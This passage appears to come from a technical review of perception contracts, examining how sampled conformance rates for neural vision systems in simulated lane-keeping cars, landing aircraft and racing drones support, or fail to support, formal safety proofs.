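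Under the relaxed invariant, the verdicts agreed on 99.9 per cent of the car's pairs in safe regions. In unsafe regions, they agreed on 80 per cent with the errors-only inequalities and 89 per cent with all four numbers. For the robot, agreement was 100 per cent in safe regions. In unsafe regions, it was 83 per cent with the errors-only inequalities and 99 per cent with all four numbers. Under the strict invariant, agreement for the car was between 90 and 92 per cent, except in unsafe regions with all four numbers, where it was 54 per cent.

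This precision differs from a conformance rate because it counts a harmful estimate as a success if the contract rejects it. A network whose every estimate was harmful could score 100 per cent. If a contract is correct, its only errors are rejections of harmless estimates, so the conformance rate equals the precision minus the share of harmful estimates. In the car's unsafe regions, the conformance rate is at most 80 or 89 per cent, depending on the inequalities, and it is lower if any of the estimates there were harmful.

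The 99.9 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because a car that tracks its lane well spends most of its time near the centre, where the relaxed invariant makes every estimate harmless. The paper doesn't report how many of the 800 runs stayed in the lane, or in how many every estimate satisfied the contract.

### Comparison with circles

Astorga and colleagues also ran Hsieh and colleagues' method on the car, at constant speed and under the relaxed invariant. They trained both methods on images of one road and tested them on images of three roads, with states drawn uniformly.

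| | Learned, errors only | Learned, all four numbers | Circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 94 s | 98 s | 5 s |
| Harmless training pairs accepted, safe regions | 100% | 99.98% | 94.7% |
| Harmless training pairs accepted, unsafe regions | 100% | 100% | 50.9% |
| Agreement on test images, safe regions | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
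| Agreement on test images, unsafe regions | 96.4% | 96.6% | 56.8% |

The circles accepted only about half of the harmless training pairs in unsafe regions, and none in the worst region. This supports the suspicion that some of LaneNet's poor scores in the earlier study came from the shape of the contract. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the circles were never meant to include every harmless pair. They also covered all 40 regions, while the learned contracts were missing in 2 or 7 regions that may have been the hardest.

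Peper and colleagues remarked that nobody had examined such contracts under changed visual conditions. The test made a small change of this kind, from one road to three, and the learned contracts still worked.

The learned contracts' agreement in unsafe regions was about 96 per cent here, but 80 to 89 per cent on the closed-loop runs. The training images also differed, so the difference in how the test states were sampled may not explain the whole gap.

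### Contracts that the solver did not prove

Some of the learned contracts lack a proof of their correctness half, which is supposed to be a theorem. Gurobi approximated the sines and arctangents in the car's equations and works with rounded decimal numbers, so it sometimes returned a spurious counterexample, a pair that the proposed contract already excluded. Astorga and colleagues used a second solver, Z3, to filter these out. When Gurobi returned only spurious counterexamples, they accepted the contract. They acknowledge that they had not, technically, proved such a contract safe, and they suggest more powerful verification methods for future work. They don't report how many contracts they accepted this way.

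In such a case, an early version of their checking code carries on as if there were no counterexample, because the developer chsieh16, in *dtree_teacher_base.py*, disabled a line that would have stopped the program with an error. The same file replaces each "less than" condition with "less than or equal to, minus 0.001", because Gurobi cannot express strict inequalities, as chsieh16 recorded in *Add documentation* in April 2022. The search therefore misses a strip about a millimetre wide along some of the contract's boundaries.

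Approximation can also make Gurobi miss a real counterexample, and Z3 cannot catch the error because it checks only the pairs that Gurobi returns. Gurobi's manual gives an example in *Nonlinear Constraints*. The line y = 2x − 1 touches the curve y = x² at (1, 1). If Gurobi replaces the curve with straight segments that join at x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, the approximation passes through (1, 1.01), the line no longer touches it, and Gurobi reports no solution. Perceptor's loop treats that result as the absence of a counterexample, so the contract passes.

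Fixed segments of this kind were the default for Gurobi's *FuncNonlinear* parameter in an older version of the manual, and the current version discourages them in favour of a method that refines the approximation as it searches. Astorga and colleagues don't say which method they used. They blame numerical errors for the learned contracts accepting slightly less than 100 per cent of the harmless training pairs in safe regions. The gaps these errors leave in the proofs are probably small compared with the distance the car moves in one step, but nobody has measured them.

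### Runs that enter an unsafe region

Even a fully proved contract would not make the tested vehicles safe. Astorga and colleagues write that the systems are "evidently not safe" with their current networks. When the car is at the edge of the road and pointing away from the lane centre, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives the car off the road. Some of the training images already show this.

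In the unsafe regions, Perceptor leaves the harmful images out of the contract. The formula it finds there can be correct, but the real network violates it on the omitted images. The safety theorem therefore does not apply to a run that enters one of these regions and may meet such an image there. The study's set of permitted starting states includes all 40 of these regions, so a run can start in one.

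Starting every run near the centre would not be enough to repair the argument, because the relaxed invariant lets the car drift up to a metre from the centre, where it can already be inside an outward-pointing region. A tighter invariant would impose a real requirement on the network near the centre instead of an empty one.

Miao and colleagues later wrote that contracts built from data can be used to prove rigorously that a car does not leave its lane. That is true of a car whose network conforms to the contract, but it isn't a result about the car and network in this study.

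Astorga and colleagues say that a proof of safety in the real environment is impossible. They describe a learned contract as a conjectured specification, a precise statement of what the network may have to satisfy for the vehicle to stay safe. In his dissertation, *Mining specifications in a new world*, Astorga (2024) presents this kind of work as a middle way between specifications that are provably correct but hard to obtain for complex programs and specifications that only fit a set of test runs.

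Testers can test such a conjecture by gathering more images in places where sensors record the vehicle's true position and checking each estimate against the formula. They can also use an image generator to search for images on which the network violates the formula, without waiting for a full drive to fail. Astorga and colleagues suggest both methods and say that each further image that satisfies the contract adds confidence. The training images have already refuted the conjecture for LaneNet in the unsafe regions.

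## Aircraft landing and drone racing: bounds fitted to sampled errors

In the lane-keeping studies, the researchers built contracts meant to be correct and then counted how often the vision system conformed to them. Li, Yang and colleagues reversed this order when they applied the method to aircraft in 2023. They first fitted a contract to the vision system's errors so that a chosen share of its estimates, such as 90 per cent, would conform, and then tried to prove the aircraft safe under that contract. If the proof failed, they excluded the lighting conditions in which the vision system did badly and tried again.

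In the landing study, the conformance rate is therefore close to a setting that the researchers chose in advance, and the finding is the range of conditions in which the proof succeeds at that setting. In lane keeping, the rate of 92 per cent was itself a finding about LaneNet.

### From a runway image to a position

A vision-based landing system would let aircraft land automatically at airports without an Instrument Landing System, the expensive ground equipment that guides airliners down. The planned approach in the study starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, 120 metres above the ground, and descends at 3 degrees. The simulated aircraft flies at 10 metres per second, so the approach takes almost four minutes. (That is 36 kilometres an hour, far slower than a light aircraft lands.)

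The perception pipeline starts with an image from a camera at the front of the aircraft. U-Net, a neural network, finds key points of the runway in the image. A classical algorithm, perspective-n-point, then estimates the camera's pose (its position and orientation) from the points' detected positions in the image and their known positions on the ground. Li, Yang and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the images but ran the actual pose-estimation code.

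Because of the camera's geometry, errors grow with distance. Suppose that a camera judged distance only by the width of a 30-metre runway, which appeared 100 pixels wide at 300 metres. An error of one pixel would then shift the estimate by about 3 metres. At 2.3 kilometres, the runway would be only 13 pixels wide, and the same error would shift the estimate by roughly 180 metres. The real algorithm uses several points and is more accurate, but a single error bound for the whole approach would still be far too loose near the ground or far too tight at the start.

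The true state consists of six numbers: three for position, two for the direction the aircraft points, and one for speed. The pipeline estimates all of them except speed. The equations of motion do not include wind.

The safety requirement is that the aircraft stay inside a sequence of boxes around the planned path, which shrink as it nears the runway. If it leaves a box, it has to abandon the approach, which is expensive but isn't a crash.

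### Fitting the centre and the radius

To build a contract, the researchers' program draws states and lighting conditions at random from a distribution that the user specifies, runs the pipeline on an image for each, and records the estimates. It then fits two functions of the true state x. Ordinary regression gives a centre c(x), which follows the typical estimate. Quantile regression gives a radius r(x), which follows the size of the errors around that centre. The contract allows every estimate within the radius:

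M(x) = { z : ‖z − c(x)‖ ≤ r(x) }

Unlike ordinary regression, quantile regression can penalise misses above and below the curve at different rates. To fit a curve that 91 per cent of the errors stay below, it applies a penalty of 0.91 for each metre by which an error exceeds the curve and 0.09 for each metre by which an error falls short of it. Let q be the share of errors below the curve. Raising the curve slightly reduces the average penalty for errors above it at a rate of 0.91(1 − q) and increases the average penalty for errors below it at a rate of 0.09q. The two rates are equal when q is 0.91, which is where the total penalty is smallest.

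For the landing system, the researchers wanted a true conformance rate of at least 90 per cent. They allowed a gap of 1 percentage point between the measured and the true rate, and a 0.1 per cent chance that the sample would mislead them by more than that. Hoeffding's inequality, which also supplied the margins in the lane-keeping study, converts these choices into a number of images:

n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500

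They rounded this up to 40,000 and required at least 91 per cent of the estimates to fall inside the contract.

The centre and radius are fitted to the same images used for the count, so the inequality doesn't strictly apply and the measured rate is slightly optimistic. With 40,000 images the effect is probably small, unless the fitted functions are very flexible. Doing the count on a fresh sample from the same distribution would avoid the problem.

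Unlike the circles in the first lane-keeping study, a contract fitted by quantile regression widens when the estimates become more scattered. Its conformance rate stays the same, but the wider contract makes the proof harder. Lowering the target conformance rate makes the proof easier. At a target of 50 per cent, the radius would be roughly the median error, and the theorem would cover an aircraft whose vision error never exceeds that radius. A successful proof therefore means little unless the target is also known.

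### Narrowing the claim until the proof succeeds

The full program, DaRePC, starts with all the lighting conditions under study and all the permitted starting states. It works as follows:

1. Fit a contract to estimates from the current lighting conditions.
2. Take a set of starting states and compute an over-approximation of the reachable set for an aircraft that may receive any estimate the contract allows.
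3. If the reachable set stays inside the boxes throughout the approach, accept these starting states.
4. If at some moment the whole reachable set is outside its box, stop and report these starting states and lighting conditions as a counterexample.
5. If the reachable set is only partly outside, split the starting states into two smaller sets, remove lighting conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and fit a new contract. Then check both smaller sets.

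Splitting the starting states helps when the reachable set is wide because the aircraft could have started in many places. Removing lighting conditions helps when the contract itself is too wide. The program always keeps one nominal condition, in which the researchers know the aircraft can land from at least one starting state.

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure as a way to discover an operating design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is claimed to work. DaRePC computes this range from the vision errors and the safety requirement, whereas engineers usually specify the range first and then try to show that the system is safe within it.

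Li, Yang and colleagues prove that the program always ends with a safe range or a counterexample if three assumptions hold. The real system must meet or break the requirement by some margin, the pipeline must conform fully to the contract, and the contract must converge to the pipeline's actual output as the range of conditions shrinks to the nominal one. The last assumption is demanding because the landing pipeline always gives the same estimate for the same state in a single lighting condition. The ideal radius is therefore zero, which a fitted curve can achieve only if it reproduces every irregularity in the network's errors.

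The test of the assumption used 80,000 samples and a target of 85 per cent. Three rounds of removing lighting conditions left 71,215 samples, and six rounds left 62,638. The allowed sets after six rounds lay inside those after three, which lay inside the original ones. The measured rates were 85.9, 87.5 and 89.1 per cent, so the narrower contracts still met the target.

The correctness proof also depends on this nesting, because the printed algorithm doesn't recheck starting states it has already accepted, even though later rounds replace the contract. The proof for those states carries over only if the final contract's allowed sets lie inside the earlier ones. They did in this test, but regression doesn't guarantee it. Rechecking all the starting states against the final contract would remove this dependence.

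The reachable sets come from Verse, a Python library. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Bansal, Wang and colleagues) used the same library in 2025 for an air taxi that lands vertically. It gave Verse the whole simulated loop, including the camera and vision, as a black box, so it needed no perception contract. Verse ran simulations from randomly sampled starting states and extrapolated to a reachable set, using an algorithm with probabilistic accuracy guarantees. If the runway study used that algorithm too, its correctness half would also rest partly on samples, taken from simulated trajectories instead of images, and would be weaker than the solver's proof that Hsieh and colleagues obtained for their lane-keeping code.

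### Light that the aircraft can land in

The landing study varied two environment parameters: ambient light and the angle between the runway and a spotlight representing the sun. Ambient light ranged from 0.2 to 1.2, with a nominal value of 1.0. The spotlight angle ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (about −6 to 34 degrees), with a nominal value of 0. The researchers also analysed fog and rain but left those results out of the paper for lack of space.

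The first set of starting states was small, at 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high, with almost no variation in direction or speed. DaRePC found a contract and a safe range of lighting after 12 rounds of refinement. The contract contained 92.4 per cent of the estimates used to fit it, and the computed reachable set stayed inside the boxes throughout the descent.

Unsurprisingly, the program discarded many combinations with ambient light below 0.6, where the scene was dark, or above 1.15. It also removed a region with near-nominal ambient light (0.95 to 1.1) and sun angles of 0.25 to 0.4 radians (14 to 23 degrees), where glare made the runway too bright for U-Net to find the key points. At the same sun angles, the pipeline worked reliably in ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6 because the sun compensated for the dimness.

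The network works in ambient light of 1.0 when the sun angle is 0, and at a sun angle of 0.3 when the light is dim, but it fails when the light is 1.0 and the sun angle is 0.3. Testing each factor separately would probably have missed this failure. Separate limits on light and sun angle can't correctly describe the safe range, because the safe limit for each depends on the other.

A pilot can calculate the sun's angle from the time and the runway's direction, but an ambient light of 0.95 is a setting in a rendering program. Someone would have to match that setting to measured daylight before the range could be used to check the light at a real airport. The study also didn't vary runway wetness, shadows or dirt on the lens, so the range doesn't account for them.

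The second set of starting states widened the altitude range from 4 metres to 40 and the length from 10 metres to 30. This time DaRePC returned a counterexample, after splitting the starting states 5 times and shrinking the lighting range 8 times. All 30 simulated landings from the returned states and conditions violated the requirement. Bad lighting can't fully explain these failures, because the returned conditions still include the nominal one.

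### Test landings

Li, Yang and colleagues then ran 30 simulated landings with the real pipeline, starting from random states in the first set and using random lighting from the safe range. All 30 landings stayed inside the boxes. The pipeline produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 29,590 (98.6 per cent) satisfied the contract.

One of the 30 runs left the computed reachable set, so the proof did not cover it. The researchers attribute this to estimates outside the contract, which are expected when conformance is below 100 per cent. The run was still safe because the boxes were larger than the reachable set, and it stayed inside them.

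Another 10 landings were flown under lighting that DaRePC had removed, and 8 of them broke the requirement. The program's choice of lighting was informative but somewhat cautious, since the other 2 landings met the requirement.

The gap between 92.4 and 98.6 per cent comes from the choice of states. The safety theorem requires conformance on every state the aircraft might reach, so the sampled region has to be large. It includes many states that a well-controlled aircraft seldom reaches, and errors seem to be larger there.

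A large sampled region can also hide failures along the aircraft's actual paths. If those paths filled 5 per cent of the region, a contract could exclude every estimate along them and still score 95 per cent. The 98.6 per cent from the test landings rules this out for the landing system, so it is the more useful of the two figures. However, consecutive images from one landing resemble each other, so 30,000 of them carry much less information than 30,000 independent images.

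Researchers on aerial refuelling faced the same dilemma: samples from a grid are easy to make independent but may misrepresent a real flight, while samples from flights are more representative but harder to make independent. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) bases its error bounds on images from seven refuelling runs, because sampling states from a grid could shift the distribution away from the one in operation. The paper acknowledges that images from one run are not independent, and it keeps a random tenth of each run's data to spread the samples out in time.

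Popular accounts of this work have left out the distinction between proof and sampling. In January 2024, Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the Illinois team had "managed to prove the safety" of landing systems for autonomous aircraft. The team proved only that an aircraft is safe if its vision conforms to the contract, subject to the doubts about Verse and nesting. The team's own data contain thousands of estimates that don't conform. Miao and colleagues, some of whom belong to the same group, later wrote, more accurately, that researchers validate conformance empirically.

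### Searching for a failed landing

Random test landings are an inefficient way to find rare failures. In 2021, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues at the University of Michigan searched for failures deliberately in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*. They used Breach, a program that varies starting conditions and disturbances to look for a run that breaks a requirement. They simulated a Beechcraft Baron 58 landing at Ann Arbor airport without wind in the X-Plane flight simulator. A neural network found the runway in each image, classical code matched it to stored reference pictures, and a perspective-n-point algorithm computed the aircraft's position over the last 800 metres.

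They first gave the controller exact data and added noise to one quantity at a time, raising the noise limit until Breach found a failed landing. The aircraft tolerated errors of up to 6.5 metres in lateral position and 2.5 degrees in heading. The vision system's average errors were 0.28 metres and 0.04 degrees, and landings that used it along the normal path met every requirement.

These tolerances resemble a rough perception contract but have no proof of correctness. Breach tested only five samples at each noise level, so it could easily have missed a damaging pattern of errors. The tests also added noise to only one quantity at a time, so they can't show what happens when lateral position and heading are both wrong.

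In the second experiment, the researchers started the aircraft from a grid of 21 by 21 positions, up to 10 metres off the path sideways and vertically. With exact data, it landed within the requirements from deviations of −6 to 7 metres sideways and −9 to 8 metres vertically. With the vision system, those ranges shrank to −4 to 6 and −7 to 6 metres, which cuts the area of acceptable positions by about two fifths. When the vision system failed, the aircraft was usually oscillating so severely that the runway had disappeared from the image. Testing a network only on images from steady flight would never reveal this failure. The region sampled for a contract has to include the attitudes that occur during such oscillations if the substitute aircraft can reach them.

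### A drone flying through gates

The second case study in the paper by Li, Yang and colleagues is a custom-built quadrotor that flies through a series of gates in a laboratory. Its state has 12 dimensions: position, velocity, three angles and their rates of change. The vision system estimates the position and the yaw angle, while other sensors can measure roll and pitch directly. The safety requirement is that the quadrotor must stay inside a pipe-shaped region that passes through the gates.

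The researchers generated images for the analysis with a neural radiance field, a neural network that learns a scene from photographs and can render it from new viewpoints. They used it to reproduce their laboratory, with adjustable fog and light. The vision code was the same as on the real drone. It is a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the drone's position, updates them using the equations of motion, and gives more weight to those that match the latest image.

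The filter, too, uses a radiance field to score its guesses. In clear, bright conditions, its task may therefore be easier in simulation than with a real camera, whose images contain blur and noise that a radiance field doesn't reproduce. The filter receives no information about fog or light, so changes in either degrade the match with the camera image.

The filter's estimates also depend on earlier images and on how sharply the drone has been turning. The researchers therefore took their samples along the planned route instead of from a box of states. This gives the filter a realistic history, but the resulting contract describes the filter only on that route, so a new arrangement of gates would need new samples.

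They called the drone's perception pipeline "highly sensitive" and set the target conformance rate at 70 per cent.

| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Target conformance rate | 90% | 70% |
| Allowed gap between measured and true rate | 1 point | 2 points |
| Accepted chance of a misleading sample | 0.1% | 1% |
| Minimum number of samples | about 34,500 | 5,756 |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
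| Conformance on the data used for fitting | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance on new runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in the accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in the removed conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

After 23 rounds, DaRePC found a safe range of fog and light close to the nominal clear, bright conditions. All 20 test flights in that range stayed inside the computed reachable set. Outside the range, 19 of 20 flights violated the requirement, so DaRePC had again found a real boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

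The proof is weak, however, because the contract excludes more than a quarter of the estimates to which the researchers fitted it, those furthest from the fitted centre. The theorem therefore applies only if the drone's vision never produces such estimates. The proof also covers only a very small set of starting states, 0.02 units across in each position coordinate and with zero initial velocity.

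Conformance rose from 72.4 per cent on the fitted data to 93.6 per cent in the test flights. Such a large increase is surprising because the samples were chosen to resemble a flight. The filter evidently did much better in the test flights, and the paper doesn't explain why. The test flights are good evidence that the drone usually passes through the gates in light fog, but they would be equally good evidence without the contract.

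### Lyapunov contracts: proving that the aircraft returns to its path

The shrinking boxes require the aircraft to be in the right place at each moment. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead requires that the aircraft always converge to within a fixed distance of its planned path. The paper uses a Lyapunov function V, a standard tool of control theory, to measure how far the system is from where it should be. If V keeps falling whenever the system is outside a target region, the system ends up in that region.

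With a perception contract M, V has to fall for every estimate that the contract allows:

dV/dt ≤ −W(x), for every state x outside the target region and every estimate in M(x)

Here W is positive outside the target region, so that V can't level off before the system gets there.

The one-dimensional car shows how vision errors limit what such a proof can achieve. Let the car steer continuously, so that dy/dt = −0.5 ŷ, and let V be ½y². If the estimate ŷ is wrong by at most r, then

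dV/dt = −0.5 y ŷ ≤ −0.5 |y| ( |y| − r )

This is negative only while |y| is greater than r. With errors of up to 0.5, the proof guarantees only that the car gets within about 0.5 of the centre. The target therefore has to be a region instead of a single point, and its size depends on how accurate the vision system is.

Li, Ji and colleagues set the landing aircraft's target at a position error of 3.6 metres, a figure they attribute to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Their function V is half the squared position error plus a term for errors in direction, and the target region is V ≤ 6.48, which is half of 3.6 squared. Vision supplies only the position in this version, because onboard sensors such as gyroscopes measure orientation.

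They chose W = 0.001 outside the target region. This is enough to prove that the aircraft eventually converges, but not that it does so before touchdown. An aircraft 10 metres off its path has a V of at least 50. If V fell by only 0.001 per second, the aircraft would take 12 hours to reach the target region, but the approach lasts less than four minutes. A real controller surely corrects the error much faster, but the condition as stated doesn't prove it. A W of about 0.19 would bring this aircraft to within 3.6 metres of its path before touchdown. The shrinking boxes in the 2023 study avoided this problem because each limit applied at a particular moment.

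To check the condition, the program divides the region of interest into a fine grid and computes an upper bound on dV/dt in each cell. It uses CROWN, a tool that encloses each nonlinear part of a formula between two linear functions and carries these bounds through the calculation. For the one-dimensional car with r = 0.5, the expression to bound in the cell from y = 0.6 to y = 1 is −0.5y² + 0.25y, whose true maximum there is −0.03. Bounding the two terms separately gives −0.18 + 0.25 = 0.07, which is too loose to show that the expression is negative. Replacing y² with its tangent line at 0.8 gives a bound of −0.01, so the cell passes.

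Here CROWN bounds a formula made up of the equations of motion, the controller, V and the fitted contract. It is not applied to the vision network, although researchers often use it to analyse neural networks. If any cell outside the target region fails, the program removes lighting conditions and fits a new contract, as DaRePC does. Unlike DaRePC, it does not split the starting states, because the condition concerns a whole region of states rather than particular runs.

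As in the lane-keeping study, the aircraft can leave the region that the program checked even while V falls. The proof therefore holds only for starting states where V is low enough that every state with an equal or lower V lies inside that region.

Li, Ji and colleagues applied the method to two sets of images and found contracts and safe operating ranges for both. One set came from the Gazebo simulator, with the same ranges of light and sun angle as in the earlier study. The other came from Google Earth and showed the approaches to Heathrow and to O'Hare in Chicago, with ambient light from 0.6 to 1 and a snow level from 0 to 0.4. The Google Earth images show real airports, so they are a harder test than a modelled runway, but the light and snow were still adjustable settings and no aircraft camera took the pictures.

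### A theorem about every image and an algorithm that delivers a rate

Under the 2025 paper's definition, a Lyapunov perception contract requires conformance for every state and every environment in scope. The paper's soundness theorem states that the algorithm's output is such a contract. But the algorithm fits the radius by quantile regression, and a separate proposition in the paper guarantees only that the true conformance rate is probably at least the target.

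These statements are incompatible unless the target is 100 per cent. A radius fitted to contain 91 per cent of the errors leaves about 9 per cent of the training images outside the contract, and each of these images is a counterexample to full conformance. In the 2023 landing study, the contract missed 7.6 per cent of some 40,000 estimates, which would be about 3,000 counterexamples, all in the program's memory when it returns its answer.

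Li, Yang and colleagues had worded the corresponding theorem more carefully in 2023. It claims only that the substitute system meets the requirement, and they say separately that the real system does too if it conforms to the contract. Mitra and colleagues blur this difference again in a table in their survey, which lists the system-level guarantee from perception contracts as non-probabilistic. The proof is non-probabilistic if the contract holds, but the evidence that the landing pipeline conforms to the contract is probabilistic.

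Raising the target to 100 per cent wouldn't fix the theorem. The radius would then have to cover the largest error in the sample, so one very inaccurate estimate could make the proof fail, and an image outside the sample could still produce a larger error. The theorem would be accurate if its conclusion were that V falls whenever the estimate conforms, and that estimates conform at no less than a certain rate under the sampling distribution. Proving a safe landing would also require knowing how far V can rise during a bad estimate and how many bad estimates can occur in a row, neither of which can be derived from the conformance rate.

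## What the sampled percentages imply for a whole landing or drive

A conformance rate is measured per image, but the safety theorem covers a run only if every estimate in it satisfies the contract. In the 30 test landings that Li and colleagues simulated, 98.6 per cent of the estimates did. Each landing used about 1,000 images, so the other 1.4 per cent is about 14 violations per landing.

Anyone who uses such a percentage to argue that a landing will be safe has to infer the true rate from a sample, the rate in a particular place and light from an average, and then the course of a whole run from single images. Larger samples and better tests can fix the sampling errors with fairly little effort, but getting from single images to a whole run is a much bigger problem.

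### Fitting and scoring on the same images

Li and colleagues scored the landing contract on the same 40,000 images they had used to fit it, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't strictly apply to the measured rate. In the extreme case where the radius could be any function, the fit might make it huge at the 40,000 sampled states and zero everywhere else. That contract would score 100 per cent on the sample and close to zero on new images.

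A simple function can't adapt to individual images in this way. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, calculated the effect for linear quantile regression. If an analyst fits a function with d coefficients to n samples so that a share α of them lie below it, the share of new samples below it is about

α − (α − ½) · d/n

With a target of 90 per cent and ten samples per coefficient, for example, the true share is about 86 per cent. The landing contract had a target of 91 per cent and 40,000 samples, so with a radius linear in the six state variables, the true share would be only about 0.006 of a percentage point below the target. The radius would need nearly 1,000 coefficients for the shortfall to reach the full point that Li and colleagues allowed as a margin.

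These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the formula assumes normally distributed inputs and a single regression, but the landing contract needs two, one for the centre and one for the radius. The reassurance also doesn't apply to very flexible functions. Bai and colleagues found severe shortfalls in coverage when they fitted neural networks to real data. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a linear model with far more coefficients than samples covers only about half of new cases, whatever the target coverage.

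A fresh test set solves the problem however flexible the contract is, and Hsieh and colleagues used one for lane keeping. With 40,000 new images and the same 0.1 per cent risk of a misleading sample, Hoeffding's margin is 0.93 percentage points. A score of 92.4 per cent on those images would show that the true rate is at least 91.4 per cent.

A fresh test would also correct for repeated attempts. The landing program fitted 13 contracts, one at the start and one after each of 12 refinements, and stopped when a proof succeeded. A contract that is too narrow by chance makes the proof easier, so stopping at the first success favours such contracts. If each contract has a 0.1 per cent chance of being misleading, the chance that at least one of the 13 is misleading can be as high as 1.3 per cent, which hardly matters. But the drone study accepted a 1 per cent chance for each of 24 contracts, so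 the total can reach 24 per cent and the nominal 99 per cent confidence could fall to 76 per cent. Testing only the final contract on new images would restore the 99 per cent.

### Confidence over many cells

In the lane-keeping study, the number of cells causes a similar loss of confidence. Each cell's lower bound, its measured rate minus 0.062, is correct with at least 90 per cent confidence, so on a grid of 160 cells as many as 16 bounds could be wrong on average. A drive passes through many cells, and a safety argument about the drive depends on all their bounds being correct.

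The standard correction is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at 10 per cent, each of the 160 cells may have an error chance of only 0.1/160, or about 1 in 1,600. With 300 images per cell, the margin becomes

√( ln(1600) / 600 ) ≈ 0.111

A cell that scores 91 per cent now has a lower bound of 79.9 per cent instead of 84.8. Even a perfect score gives a bound of only 88.9 per cent, so no cell on the grid could have a bound above 90. An exact binomial calculation is less conservative and gives 97.6 per cent for a perfect score. Restoring the margin to 0.062 would take about 960 images per cell, or 154,000 in total instead of 48,000, which is feasible in a simulator.

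The joint bounds also protect against a selection effect. Hsieh and colleagues highlighted the cells with rates above 90 per cent, but the highest of 160 noisy scores are partly due to luck. Because the joint bounds hold for all cells at once, they remain valid for whichever cells someone picks out afterwards.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, included this correction from the start. They divided the states of a car's automatic emergency brake into bins and split the permitted chance of error among the bins so that all the bounds hold at once. Peper and colleagues made only part of the correction in their analysis of a simulated car that has to climb a hill. Their theorem states a confidence for the whole model, but their printed algorithm splits the permitted chance of error only among the 11 ranges of vision error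 within a bin, not among the roughly 1,000 bins of states.

### An average and the places it covers

Even if testers knew a conformance rate exactly, it would still be an average. The patch of glare that Li and colleagues found covers 3.2 per cent of their lighting range. If the pipeline had failed on every image from this patch and on no others, its conformance rate with lighting drawn uniformly would have been 96.8 per cent, well above the 90 per cent target. But the light changes little during a four-minute approach, so an aircraft landing in that glare might not have received a single conforming estimate.

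Li and colleagues did find the patch, and they published the conformance rate for each small piece of the lighting range that their program kept, but they did not break the rate down by the aircraft's position. The final contract misses 7.6 per cent of the estimates used to fit it. If the sampled positions were spread evenly along the approach and all the misses came from one stretch, that stretch could be 175 metres long, and every aircraft would fly through it for 17 seconds without a conforming estimate. The test landings make such a long stretch unlikely, because their violation rate of 1.4 per cent would amount to only about 3 seconds of a landing.

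Dividing the range more finely helps, but a sample still can't support a claim about every state. The landing study varied six state variables and two lighting parameters. Spread over these eight dimensions, 40,000 images are equivalent to a grid with fewer than four values per variable. A bad region could easily fit between the grid points. Ruling this out requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast the errors can change from one state to the next.

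### From one image to a thousand

If each image in a landing had a 98.6 per cent chance of conforming, independently of the others, only about one landing in a million would be free of violations. Real violations are not independent, so the number of landings without any depends on how the violations are distributed. The 30 test landings contained 410 violations in total. All 410 could have occurred in a single landing, or every landing could have had a dozen or so. Li and colleagues report only the total, so the theorem could cover anywhere from 0 to 29 of the landings. It does not cover the one landing that left the computed reachable set, which is impossible without a violation.

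The union bound also applies here, however the violations cluster, so the chance of at least one violation in a landing is at most 1,000 times the average violation rate per image. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance of a landing without violations, that rate must be no more than 1 in 100,000. The rate in the test landings was nearly 1,400 times that limit.

Showing that a rate is this low takes a large sample. Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication they have never seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple rule: after n cases without the event, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its probability is 3/n. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the rule requires 300,000 images without a violation. If there is one violation, the number rises to about 474,000. Hoeffding's inequality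 is impractical here because it ignores how rare the event is, and so would require about 15 billion images for a margin of 1 in 100,000.

The figures for a drive are larger. The lane-keeping car in Hsieh and colleagues' model gets a new estimate ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. Showing a 99 per cent chance of an hour without violations would require almost 11 million violation-free images.

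These images must also be independent and come from the states and conditions that occur in actual runs. A tester could simulate 300,000 landings and take one image from each at a random moment, but 300,000 safe landings would already be far better evidence than the images.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, describe the same difficulty. If at most a share α of runs may fail, a union bound over T steps allows each step a failure probability of only α/T, so the error bounds become too wide to be useful as T grows. They instead treat a whole run as one sample and calibrate error bounds that, with probability 1 − α, should hold at every step of a new run. This works because separate runs can be independent even though the images within a run are not.

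### Thirty landings without a contract

All 30 of the test landings were safe. If the true share of safe landings is p, the chance of seeing 30 out of 30 is p³⁰, which is below 5 per cent unless p is at least 0.905. So the landings show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90.5 per cent of landings are safe, given starting states and lighting drawn as in the test. For the drone, 20 safe flights out of 20 give 86.1 per cent. These calculations use no contract or reachable set. (The program did choose the lighting range, but it did so before the test landings, so they are a fair test of that range.)

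An argument based on the contract can never support a higher figure than counting the safe landings directly in the same sample. According to the theorem, every landing without violations is safe, so there are at least as many safe landings as violation-free ones. At best, 29 of the 30 landings were violation-free, which would support a figure of only 85.1 per cent.

The two approaches also need about the same number of images:

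| Share of landings to be shown safe, with 95% confidence | Safe landings needed, counted directly | Images in those landings | Violation-free independent images needed, using the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 29,000 | 30,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 299,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 2,995,000 | 3,000,000 |

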